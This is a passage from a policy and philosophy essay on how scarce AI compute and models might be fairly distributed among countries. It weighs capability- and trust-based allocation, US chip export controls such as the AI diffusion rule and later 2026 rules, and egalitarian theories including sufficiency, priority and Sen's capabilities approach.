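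The reply answers the charge of inefficiency only if the allocator counts results over a long enough period. A cluster at a university in Nairobi might produce fewer papers this year than the same cluster in Zurich, but it might also train engineers who would otherwise have emigrated or never learned the trade. A capability rule that counted those engineers would measure the chips' benefits more fully and would sometimes favour Nairobi, but the allocator would have to rely on forecasts that every applicant has a reason to inflate.

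### The first unit and the thousandth

Another objection is that returns diminish. A country with thousands of chips has already used them on its best projects, so the next chip goes to a less valuable one, while a country with no chips has yet to start its best projects.

Suppose a country's output is its skill multiplied by the square root of its compute. Country A has a skill of 3, country B has a skill of 1, and they share 100 units of compute.

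| Units to A and B | A's output | B's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 90 and 10 | 28.5 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| 50 and 50 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 28.3 |

The 90–10 split gives the highest total, because at that point one more unit would add the same amount in either country. Even an allocator who cares only about output would therefore be mistaken to give everything to the more capable country. The capability rule, properly stated, already accounts for diminishing returns, and it still gives B much less than half.

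Some evidence suggests that people gain less from AI the more skilled they are. Khatri and Khanal cite a study of customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average and by 30 percent among novices. Castellacci and colleagues report that researchers who are not native English speakers are among those whose number of papers has increased most. But these findings compare individuals. The novice agents had the same office, electricity and software as their experienced colleagues, whereas a poor country may lack the infrastructure that a rich one has.

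A country may also need a minimum allocation before it can produce anything. If B could produce nothing with fewer than 40 units, perhaps because it had to staff a data centre first, the best split in the example would give A everything. Training a frontier model has such a threshold, far higher than most countries could meet, but using a model to answer a nurse's questions does not. The objection is therefore strong for using AI models, weaker for hosting them, and barely applies to building them.

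### Gains that stay where they are

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because without it the capability rule may raise the total while leaving some countries worse off. In the example, B loses more than half its output when an equal split is replaced by the 90–10 split. B is better off overall only if just over half of A's gain reaches it.

Some gains spread easily. A published theorem is as useful in Lima as in Boston, however many other people are using it. Khatri and Khanal assume, as part of a conceptual scheme, that advances by a few specialists will spread to everyone else, but they don't measure this. The historical evidence is mixed. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. AI products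 spread fast, but the income they generate may not. Anthropic notes that electricity and the combustion engine brought both huge growth and a great divergence in living standards.

Even within science, AI can benefit the researchers who use it without benefiting their field. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which researchers who worked with AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 percent. They conclude that there is good evidence for individual gains but not for faster progress overall. Much of that evidence concerns earlier, weaker tools, so it can't settle what current models contribute to discovery.

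Patents, prices and export rules can also keep gains from spreading. Effective drug combinations for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year, and most Africans who needed them had to wait until cheap generic versions arrived in the following decade. A medicine that AI helps to design could be delayed in the same way. Software is easy to copy, but a government can block its export, as the US government briefly did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

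Losses can spread between countries too. Murugan and colleagues point out that Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador receive about a quarter of their GDP from relatives working abroad, mostly in the United States. If AI reduced demand for those workers, families in Tegucigalpa would lose income even if they had never used it.

The best reply is to make sharing a condition of receiving the compute. An allocator could require recipients to publish their results, license medicines to generic manufacturers, or sell services abroad at lower prices. These terms would make the fourth premise true where it otherwise wouldn't be. They would also change the rule, because a capable country that refused them would lose its priority.

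### What the argument would establish

If all four premises hold, the argument gives a good reason to put scarce chips where they will produce the most, but not to refuse anyone a model, since weights can be copied freely and light use takes little compute. Answering millions of queries does use scarce chips, so a supplier could fairly charge heavy users more during a shortage, wherever they are, including California.

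The argument also does not strictly concern countries, since people can run jobs on a chip without living near it. India uses little Claude per person, yet it accounts for 5.8 percent of all use on Claude.ai, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic. A rule that ranked India by its average would turn away many skilled engineers in favour of less skilled users elsewhere. It would be more efficient to judge projects, putting data centres wherever power is cheap and giving computing time to the best proposals from anywhere. A supplier that wanted to deny a whole country access to a model would need another reason, such as the harm its government might do with the model.

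## Trustworthiness as a ground for access

Governments that refuse to supply a country with advanced AI usually give security as the reason. A security argument can justify withholding even a model that costs almost nothing to copy, which the capability rule cannot do. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI can do grave harm.
2. Some states would misuse it, or would let it leak to others who would.
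3. Suppliers can tell which states these are.
4. Withholding access from those states prevents much of the harm.
5. The harm avoided outweighs what the excluded countries lose.
6. Suppliers should therefore withhold access from states they judge untrustworthy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, made the case for the first two steps in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025). It warns that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. These forecasts rest largely on the judgement of government experts. The bureau adds that any export raises the risk of theft, even when the buyer has passed security checks and its government is an ally with strong export controls. On that view, no country is perfectly trustworthy,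 so a supplier has to decide how much risk to accept.

Telling the risky states from the rest is harder, because even a good test misclassifies some countries. Suppose that 10 countries out of 150 would let chips leak, and that a test catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in ten of the other 140. The supplier would refuse 23 countries, 14 of which would be safe. Testing the company that will hold the chips, rather than its whole country, would avoid some of these wrongful refusals.

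One inequality combines the fourth and fifth premises. A supplier should refuse a country if

p × H × w > B

where p is the probability that access leads to harm, H is the size of the harm, w is the share of it that refusal would prevent, and B is the benefit lost. Say that access would bring benefits worth 10 and a 2 percent chance of harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 20, so refusal is right if it prevents all of it. But if the country could do three-quarters of the same damage with Chinese technology, refusal prevents only 5 and costs 10.

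The security argument is strongest against exporting weights and large clusters of chips, and weakest against letting people use a chatbot, because a supplier can cut off online customers but can't recover stolen weights.

### The Framework for AI Diffusion

The Biden administration's AI export rule, published a week before it left office, partly based access on trustworthiness. It left people free to query American models online and did not restrict open-weight models. It restricted exports of secret model weights and of large quantities of chips, and sorted countries into three tiers, as the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains.

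The first tier held 18 allies and partners of the United States. Four are its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), three are in East Asia (Japan, South Korea and Taiwan), and eleven are in Europe (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway). Companies based in these countries could buy almost any number of chips once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and officials would deny their applications by default. All other countries were in the second tier.

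A second-tier country could obtain chips in several ways. The bureau set the limits in units of total processing performance, its measure of a chip's computing power. The Carnegie Endowment equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Route | Limit in units | Approximate H100s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | The seller notifies the bureau |
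| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | 50,000 | The country has not reached its cap |
| Licences under a raised cap | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 | The government gives Washington security assurances |
| Validated national company | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company per country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | The company passes a security review |

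To become validated, a company had to make commitments on physical and computer security that officials could verify. It also had to disclose its dealings with governments and armed forces in the third tier, and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for instance through large-scale surveillance. A validated company's chips did not count towards the country's cap, and one country could have several such companies.

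Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies based in the first tier could apply for a broader status that let them build data centres in most of the world. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power in second-tier countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The administration was in effect using the big cloud companies as gatekeepers, since they had a record of guarding equipment and were within reach of American law.

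### What the tiers measured

The route for validated national companies came closest to a rule based only on trust. Officials would examine the company that would hold the chips, and a company that improved its security could get more of them. Even so, a validated company could not reach the frontier, because the bureau set the limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It argued that a delay would give developers time to understand each generation of models and make it safer before it spread. But it also stated that national security requires the United States to lead in AI, which is a reason to limit even a trustworthy company in Chile.

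To place a country in the first tier, the bureau required that its government have measures to stop chips being passed on, and that its companies be likely to use AI to advance the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. Meeting the first criterion is a sign of trustworthiness, but the second is closer to a test of alliance. A neutral country that guarded chips well could therefore be kept out of the first tier because it didn't share American foreign policy aims.

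Formal alliance doesn't explain the list either. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the second tier, while Ireland, which is not in NATO, was in the first. Some first-tier countries had bargaining power because American controls on China depend on their cooperation. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes the chips. Estonia, a NATO member in the second tier, would probably guard chips carefully but lacked that bargaining power.

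Within the second tier, the default cap did not vary with a country's trustworthiness or population. Luxembourg had the same cap as India, which has about 2,000 times as many people.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) helps explain this mixture by distinguishing three aims of American policy. Control means keeping the most powerful systems in the hands of the United States and close allies. Promotion means selling American products abroad before competitors do. Leverage means trading access for concessions. The Biden rule was a compromise among the three. Only control gives a supplier a reason to ask whether a country is trustworthy, and a supplier seeking control may also deny access to trustworthy countries to stay ahead of them.

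### Complaints and withdrawal

Poland objected to its place in the second tier, and the Carnegie Endowment reports similar complaints from Israel and India. Carnegie agrees that Poland and Israel belonged in the first tier, along with Switzerland, Portugal and the rest of the European Union, because they posed little risk of smuggling. The rule put 10 EU members in the first tier and 17 in the second, although goods move freely among all 27.

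These countries could also complain that the rule let second-tier governments negotiate a doubled cap but did not mention promotion to the first tier. The Carnegie Endowment thought this omission encouraged the belief that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

Most governments would have lost little in practice. Few data centres contain close to 50,000 advanced chips, and only countries planning very large ones were likely to reach the cap soon. India was one of these, so the Carnegie Endowment proposed a higher limit for it. The insult may have mattered more to Poland than any shortage of chips.

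American companies were angrier. Nvidia and Oracle, which had sales to lose, lobbied hard against the rule, and Oracle called it the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry. The rule's supporters included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose company might gain from limits on foreign competitors.

In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the announcement came amid protests from industry and American partners. None of the stated reasons was that second-tier countries had proved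 safer than expected, so the administration had changed the weight it gave to exports and diplomacy rather than its judgement of who could be trusted.

### The promotion of the United Arab Emirates

In 2023, the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, partly because of its close ties with China. It granted some licences only after months of negotiation. The Emirati technology company G42 gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and partnered with Microsoft. The Biden rule then placed the Emirates in the second tier.

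In July 2026, the bureau moved the UAE into a group of trusted trading partners known in the export regulations as A:5. Ata reports in *US eases export controls on UAE* that it was the first Arab country to join. The department also let the Emirati government and selected companies receive AI chips and servers without individual licences, under a framework the two countries signed in May 2025. As part of that framework, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic investment in AI infrastructure with investment in the United States.

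The Commerce Department gave two main reasons for the change: the countries' military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion or misuse of American technology. Only the second concerns trustworthiness rather than alliance, and a promise is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than a record. Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, credited the strength of his country's export controls for the change.

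One way to separate trust from bargaining is to ask whether a concession makes the chips safer. Removing Huawei's equipment plausibly did, if American officials were right to fear that China could use it to gain access. Investing in American data centres does not make a server in Abu Dhabi harder to steal. Because the UAE offered security measures, military partnership and money together, nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much each mattered. A clearer test of the role of trust would be whether a poor country with equally good controls and nothing to invest could get the chips.

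Neither of the department's reasons concerned the treatment of Emirati citizens. But the bureau had cited mass surveillance as one of the harms in 2025, and a data centre could be used for it even if no chips ever leaked. A trust rule that covers only leaks therefore addresses half of the second premise.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. It took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies,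 on the ground that these do not pose the same threat.

Another part of the rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with forbidden users. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing under American export rules.

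The risk that chips will be diverted is a better ground for a trust rule than shared foreign policy aims, and some evidence supports using it here. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described Malaysia and Thailand as smuggling hotspots. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia's chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Suspicion of one company is weak evidence against a whole country, particularly one that says it enforces the law. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports Singapore's reply that it was "a trusted international business hub" and did not condone the use of its name to evade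 other countries' laws.

Companies based in the United States do not need a licence for the five countries if the required reports are filed. An American-owned data centre in Johor, Malaysia, can therefore receive chips that a Malaysian-owned one next door would need a licence to get. The US government can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones, which is a security reason for treating them differently. The exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors, so it promotes American companies as well as controlling access to chips.

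The timing of the announcement suggests bargaining, because it came as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings. It also mentions another motive, which is that the head of the Commerce Department was under pressure to act after journalists found that the department had ignored smuggling. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the department took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

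The risk of diversion may still be real, but American policy towards China makes the concern look less consistent. Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, directly to Chinese buyers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that this policy makes enforcement harder and gives China high-end chips that it could not otherwise obtain. A Singaporean company can fairly ask why it needs a licence to guard against its chips reaching China when the United States allows direct sales there. Officials could answer that they decide which chips are sold to China and on what terms, which they cannot do with smuggled chips.

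### Leaks and substitutes

The US government never enforced the three-tier system, so there are no results to judge it by. The evidence on whether withholding access works comes from narrower controls, which the United States first imposed on China in October 2022 and later extended to other countries.

Buyers quickly found ways round the export controls. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Others bought chips through intermediaries. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which suggests that evasion is substantial, though the figure is uncertain because smugglers don't disclose their sales.

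Chip smuggling also moved to Southeast Asia after Washington tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that new controls in Southeast Asia would push it towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later, Brazil was on the American list. That fits the prediction, but it shows only where officials see a risk, not how many chips passed through Brazil.

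Technical limits also create loopholes. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the first controls relied heavily on the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or adjust after a sale. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The Biden rule might have had a similar weakness, because it allowed each second-tier company about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and a buyer could have set up several shell companies to collect many times that number. The Carnegie Endowment suggested cutting the allowance to about 300.

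Defenders of the controls can accept this evidence and still argue that leaky controls are better than none. Smugglers have to find intermediaries and hide shipments, and they can't easily ask Nvidia for repairs. China has also received far less new compute than the United States since 2022. The controls probably explain part of that gap, but American companies have spent far more on data centres, and nobody has measured how large China's share would be without restrictions.

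Another objection is that excluded countries will buy from China. Oracle and other critics of the Biden rule warned that it would give most of the world's AI market to companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. In the inequality above, w would fall while B stayed the same for the Americans who lost the sales. Biden officials replied that China could not export advanced chips in large numbers. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own AI chips, and China was still smuggling and stockpiling Western chips for use at home.

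That was a good reply in January 2025, but it weakens if Chinese production grows. CSIS notes that Huawei released a phone in 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although American controls were meant to hold Chinese manufacturers at about 14 nanometres. The reply also applies only to chips. A government that is denied an American model can already download a Chinese one close to the frontier.

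Controls can also hurt countries that stay with American suppliers. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) think the November rule could harm the region's reputation and slow its AI plans, but they also see a chance for its governments to tighten oversight. If those governments catch more smugglers as a result, the rule, which was supposed to measure how trustworthy these countries are, will also have made them more trustworthy.

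### What a fair trust rule would need

A supplier can fairly refuse a government access on security grounds only if the refusal follows from the risk that government poses. The supplier therefore has to publish its criteria, each of which must bear on misuse or leakage. Enforcement of export law, the security of data centres and the independence of the courts that review surveillance would qualify, but investment in the supplier's economy would not. Agreement with the supplier's foreign policy would count only if the supplier could show that disagreement made misuse more likely.

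Published criteria are of little use without evidence that applicants meet them. But a rule that relied only on past conduct would favour countries that already had access, since the others have no record to show. Applicants should be able to prove themselves in other ways, such as letting inspectors count their chips, much as buyers of nuclear technology accept inspections. The supplier could start with a small shipment and send larger ones after each clean audit. Judging companies separately would also keep a dishonest firm in Singapore from ruining the prospects of honest firms there.

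A supplier that refuses a country access should explain why and let the country respond. The Commerce Department issued the November rule without prior notice and invited comments for 60 days afterwards. Speed can be necessary, because advance warning lets smugglers rush their orders, and an emergency order like the one that suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026 leaves no time for a hearing. A review could still follow within weeks. Ideally someone other than the supplier would conduct it, since an official who wants a trade concession has a reason to find a security risk. Governments are unlikely to let foreigners overrule them on national security, but they might let an outside panel check the facts, such as whether chips reported missing are in fact missing.

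A country that is refused access also needs a way to earn it. If its government knows which reforms would bring more access, it has a reason to make them, and smuggling would hurt the whole country's chances. Once the reforms are in place, the supplier must raise the country's status. It should be equally ready to lower the status of an ally that becomes careless.

The desire to keep leverage works against this condition. The Carnegie Endowment recommends telling governments that promotion is possible, but not exactly what they must do to earn it, because vagueness preserves American bargaining power. That may be sensible diplomacy, but a country that doesn't know the requirements can't tell whether Washington wants better security or lower tariffs, so it has less reason to spend money on security.

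Even a fair rule that based access on trustworthiness would only give countries permission to buy AI chips. Malawi, for example, could pass every audit and still be unable to afford them.

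## What equal access can mean

People who think Malawians have as strong a claim to advanced AI as Americans would not be satisfied if Malawi were only permitted to buy chips it can't afford. But they may disagree about what Malawians have a claim to. The Indian government and UNESCO have both used the slogan "AI for All". In *Integration of Soft and Hard Laws*, Xiao and Sun (2025) find three aims behind it: technology that every person can afford, systems that neither discriminate nor deepen inequality, and a share for every country. These aims can conflict, because giving every country the same amount would give small countries far more per person than large ones.

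### Shares for states and shares for people

Suppose an allocator has 1,000 units of compute to divide among four countries. A has many people who can use compute productively, B has a larger but less skilled population, C is very large but has few skilled users for its size, and D is tiny.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (millions) | 10 | 60 | 129 | 1 |
| Skilled users (thousands) | 500 | 300 | 190 | 10 |
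| Units if shares are equal per state | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Units if shares are equal per person | 50 | 300 | 645 | 5 |
| Units under a capability rule | 500 | 300 | 190 | 10 |
| Units under a trust rule | 625 | 375 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the capability rule divides compute among countries in proportion to how many skilled users each has. The trust rule does the same, but only among the countries that pass a security test, which are A and B.

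Equal shares per state follow the principle of the United Nations General Assembly, where Tuvalu and India have one vote each. In the example, a resident of D gets 129 times as much compute as a resident of C. Equal shares per person remove that difference by giving every country 5 units per million people. D then receives so little that it might do better to rent computing time abroad than to run its own machines.

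A small country doesn't always gain from equality. D gets twice as much under the capability rule as under equal shares per person, because 1 percent of its people are skilled users, compared with 0.5 percent across the four countries. C loses most from the capability rule. If each government wanted only the largest share for itself, A and B would choose the trust rule, C would choose equal shares per person, and D would choose equal shares per state.

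### One formula for all four rules

All four divisions follow from one formula. Give each country a weight w, and assume that its benefit from x units of compute is w × ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of a country's compute then adds the same benefit, so returns diminish. The allocator chooses the shares that make the total benefit as large as possible:

maximise Σ w × ln(x), where Σ x = 1,000

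One more unit adds about w/x to a country's benefit. If w/x were higher in B than in A, the allocator could raise the total by moving a unit from A to B. At the best division, w/x is therefore the same in every country, which means that shares are proportional to weights:

x = 1,000 × w / Σw

If every country has a weight of 1, each gets 250 units. Weighting countries by population gives equal shares per person, and weighting them by number of skilled users gives the capability rule. Setting the weights of countries C and D to zero gives the trust rule.

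To see what a weight means, suppose a country spreads its compute, x, evenly over its n people, and each person's benefit is ln(x/n). The country's total benefit is n × ln(x) − n × ln(n). The allocator can ignore the last term because it doesn't depend on x. Weighting by population therefore counts everyone's gain equally, while weighting by skilled users counts only those users' gains. If every state has the same weight, a gain to one resident of D counts as much as the same gain to each of 129 residents of C.

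In this model, supporters of merit and equality can use the same arithmetic and disagree only about whose gains count and how much. Part of that disagreement may be factual. Someone who cares equally about everyone would weight countries by skilled users if they believed that only those users gained from compute. But a patient who has never used a computer gains when a doctor uses AI to read her scan. The more such gains reach unskilled people in the same country, the closer the weights should be to population.

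The shares also depend on the choice of a logarithm. In the earlier two-country example, which used a square root, a country with three times the skill received nine times the compute, whereas with a logarithm it would receive three times as much. If returns diminished faster still, so that one more unit added w/x² rather than w/x, shares would be proportional to the square roots of the weights. The capability rule would then give the four countries 395, 306, 243 and 56 units. If returns diminish fast enough, an allocator with no interest in equality can still give states nearly equal shares.

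### An equal chance to obtain access

Countries could also have an equal chance of getting AI without getting equal amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* arranges versions of this idea by how many obstacles they treat as unfair. The most formal version requires only that no law or official ban keeps anyone out. A stricter version, which the encyclopedia calls meritocratic, adds that the best-qualified applicant must win. This version of equal opportunity is a merit rule with an open contest. Applicants are equal only in their right to be judged by the same criteria, which a trust rule with published standards could also give them.

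The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that shows why letting everyone compete is not enough. Its honoured warriors once came only from wealthy families. After a reform, anyone may compete and the strongest candidates win, but the rich still take every place because the poor are too badly nourished to have a realistic chance.

A contest for computing time could also favour applicants who already have an advantage. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing facilities that give priority to projects in the public interest, with transparent criteria and independent review. This would be fairer than an auction, but *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) warns that rules for allocating publicly funded compute can favour institutions that already have administrative and financial capacity. A university with a grants office and steady electricity will usually submit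 a better application than one without either, even if its researchers are no more talented.

Rawls's answer was fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social class they were born into. Rawls had a single society in mind. Across borders, his rule would require that equally able and hard-working researchers in Lilongwe and Zurich have the same chance of obtaining compute. Better selection methods could help. The encyclopedia suggests that a university could use a well-designed maths test to find ability that school grades conceal, and a small trial allocation might reveal a laboratory's ability in the same way. But if the researcher in Lilongwe really is less skilled because she never had a computer to practise on, an accurate test will show that. The allocator would then have to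 invest in her training or accept a less qualified applicant.

### Enough for everyone

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it doesn't matter morally whether everyone has the same, as long as everyone has enough. This view is known as sufficiency. Almost all egalitarians agree that everyone should have enough, but they reject the further claim that inequality above that level has no moral importance.

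Suppose basic health and school services need 2 units of compute per million people. Equal shares per person meet that standard everywhere in the four-country example. Equal shares per state leave C just short, at 1.94 units per million, and the capability rule leaves it at 1.47. Providing the minimum everywhere would take 400 of the 1,000 units, and on Frankfurt's view the allocator could divide the rest by merit.

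It is hard to decide how much is enough. A chatbot that seemed generous in 2023 would be a poor minimum now. An allocator could tie the minimum to a fixed task, such as answering a nurse's questions accurately, or to some fraction of what the best-supplied countries have. The fixed task is easier to defend on Frankfurt's terms, since a fraction would make each country's minimum depend on what others have. But the allocator would have to revise the tasks regularly as schools, banks and ministries came to expect people to have AI.

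### Priority to the worst off

*Equality or Priority?* (1995), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, distinguishes concern for equality from concern for people who are badly off. On what Parfit called the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

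*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simple version for two groups. The allocator maximises

k × (benefit to the worst-off group) + (benefit to the better-off group)

where k is greater than 1. Suppose the allocator can give the worse-off group a benefit of 6 or the better-off group a benefit of 10. If k is 1.5, the larger benefit wins by 10 to 9. If k is 2, the smaller one wins by 12 to 10. Parfit admitted that his view doesn't determine how much priority the worse off should have, so people who accept it can still disagree about most allocations. A stricter rule, called maximin, chooses whatever is best for the worst-off group and allows any inequality that helps them.

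The Priority View gives priority to the worst off, so a supporter might send a chip to a country with few chips even if it did somewhat less good there than elsewhere. This view can therefore justify supplying a country where part of the supply is wasted because of poor electricity. It is easy to confuse with the argument from diminishing returns, which favours a country with few chips only when a chip does more good there.

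The allocator must still decide who is worst off. The country with the least compute is not necessarily the poorest, and a poor country may contain rich people. Parfit also distinguished people who are worst off over their whole lives from those whose needs are most urgent now. A middle-income country could need AI more urgently during an epidemic than a poorer country does in an ordinary year.

### Levelling down

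Parfit used the term "telic egalitarians" for people who think inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, removing an inequality makes the world better in one respect, even when it harms some people and helps nobody. Many people find this implication absurd, and Parfit called that the Levelling Down Objection.

In June 2026, while Anthropic had two of its models switched off for every customer, no customer in any country could use them, so access was equal. Anthropic did not do this for the sake of equality, but a telic egalitarian, who values equality in itself, would have to welcome that one aspect of the shutdown. Moving chips from A to C is different, because C gains. Levelling down is more tempting with models than with chips, because a developer can give a model to one country without taking it from another. Refusing to release a model to anyone because some countries can't run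 it would level everyone down.

Most telic egalitarians reply that equality is not all that matters, so levelling down usually makes things worse overall. Parfit called those who think it always makes things worse "Moderates". A Moderate prefers a world with half the people at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100. But the same Moderate may prefer everyone at 100 to a world with half at 70 and half at 200, even though the unequal world has more total welfare. A Moderate can therefore coherently oppose a capability rule whose gains don't spread.

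Parfit (2012) argued that the reply does not remove the objection, because it still implies that something is good about harming some people for nobody's benefit. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that implication. He thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, though he would not blind anyone. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view. Whether he is right depends on whether an outcome can be worse in any respect if it is worse for no one, and philosophers still disagree about that.

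Other versions of equality avoid the problem. Deontic egalitarians, as Parfit called them, do not think inequality is bad in itself. They may think that people have a right to an equal share, or that a distributor who gives out unequal shares without a good reason acts unfairly. They can then say that people with less should be raised up, and that nobody has a claim to see others brought down. The Priority View and sufficiency also avoid the problem, because neither counts a loss to the better off as a gain. Equal opportunity avoids it only if its supporters want people to have good chances as well as equal ones, because closing every contest would make everyone's chances equal.

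The deontic view may not apply across borders. Parfit pointed out that many such views cover only the members of one community, or only people who produced something together. On such a view, a Malawian may have no claim on an American company, however poor she is. Some deontic egalitarians also object only to inequality that somebody causes. This restriction matters less for AI than for oil, since companies and officials decide where chips go. Readers can't tell from the rules in the table which kind of egalitarian would propose them. Someone could support equal shares per person, for instance, because they think inequality is bad or because they think each person has a right to a share.

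### Equal ability to achieve results

Two people with equal resources may be able to do very different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) recounts Sen's example of a disabled person who has the same resources as someone able-bodied. She has to spend much of hers on a wheelchair, and even then she can't enter every building. Sen concluded that equality should concern what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. Health, laws, climate and other conditions that affect how well someone can turn resources into capabilities are called conversion factors.

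This capabilities approach can require the opposite of the capability rule, despite the similar names. In the two-country example, equalizing output would mean giving 10 units to the more skilled country and 90 to the other, the reverse of the capability rule's split. Each country would then produce 9.5, for a total of 19.0 rather than 31.6. That is a large loss, but Sen's approach doesn't require anyone to accept it. Building power lines or training engineers might raise the weaker country's ability at much lower cost than sending it chips.

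Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, apply the capabilities approach to AI because people in different societies need different things to reach the same level of well-being, a difference that figures such as GDP per person conceal. They use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a dignified life requires, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. Everyone should reach a threshold level of each, so this version of equal access resembles sufficiency more than equality and avoids the Levelling Down Objection.

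Sahebi and Formosa argue that fair access to AI is only part of what justice requires, because the industry also puts "downward pressure" on the capabilities of people in poorer countries. Mineral mining can poison nearby water, workers who label disturbing material may suffer trauma, and surveillance systems can make people afraid to move about freely. A country could receive its full share of compute and still suffer these harms.

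Sahebi and Formosa's evidence shows the direction of these effects better than their size. They acknowledge that it is hard to say where the thresholds lie, and argue that people already close to them have little to spare. That is a good reason to stop the harms, but an allocator can't use it to decide how many chips Malawi should get, which depends on what Malawians could do with them and what else they lack.

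### Levels of access and harm to others

The four-country example treats all compute as interchangeable, which hides the difference between using, hosting and building AI. If training a frontier model took 600 units, no country could build one under equal shares per state or under the capability rule. Under equal shares per person, only C would have enough compute, but it might lack the engineers. Under the trust rule, only A could build one.

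The example also leaves out harm to others. A weight of zero reproduces the result of the trust rule, but for the wrong reason, because it implies that gains to people in C and D don't count. A supplier worried about security may care about those people and still fear what their governments would do with the chips. A better model would subtract h × x from each country's benefit, where h is the expected harm to others from each unit. At the best division, w/x − h would be the same in every country. A riskier country would get less than a safer one with the same weight, but it would always get something, because in this model the first small amount of compute is extremely valuable.

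Refusing a country all access makes more sense when the first unit of access brings most of the danger. This applies more to model weights than to chips, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, while a small shipment of chips supports only a small amount of misuse.

### Equality between people who use AI agents

None of the rules in the table determines who inside a country can use its compute. A government could reserve all of it for the army, or companies could sell it to the highest bidders. Xiao and Sun give an example of unequal access from early 2025, when free users of ChatGPT could run OpenAI's Deep Research tool twice a month, while customers paying $200 a month could run it up to 100 times.

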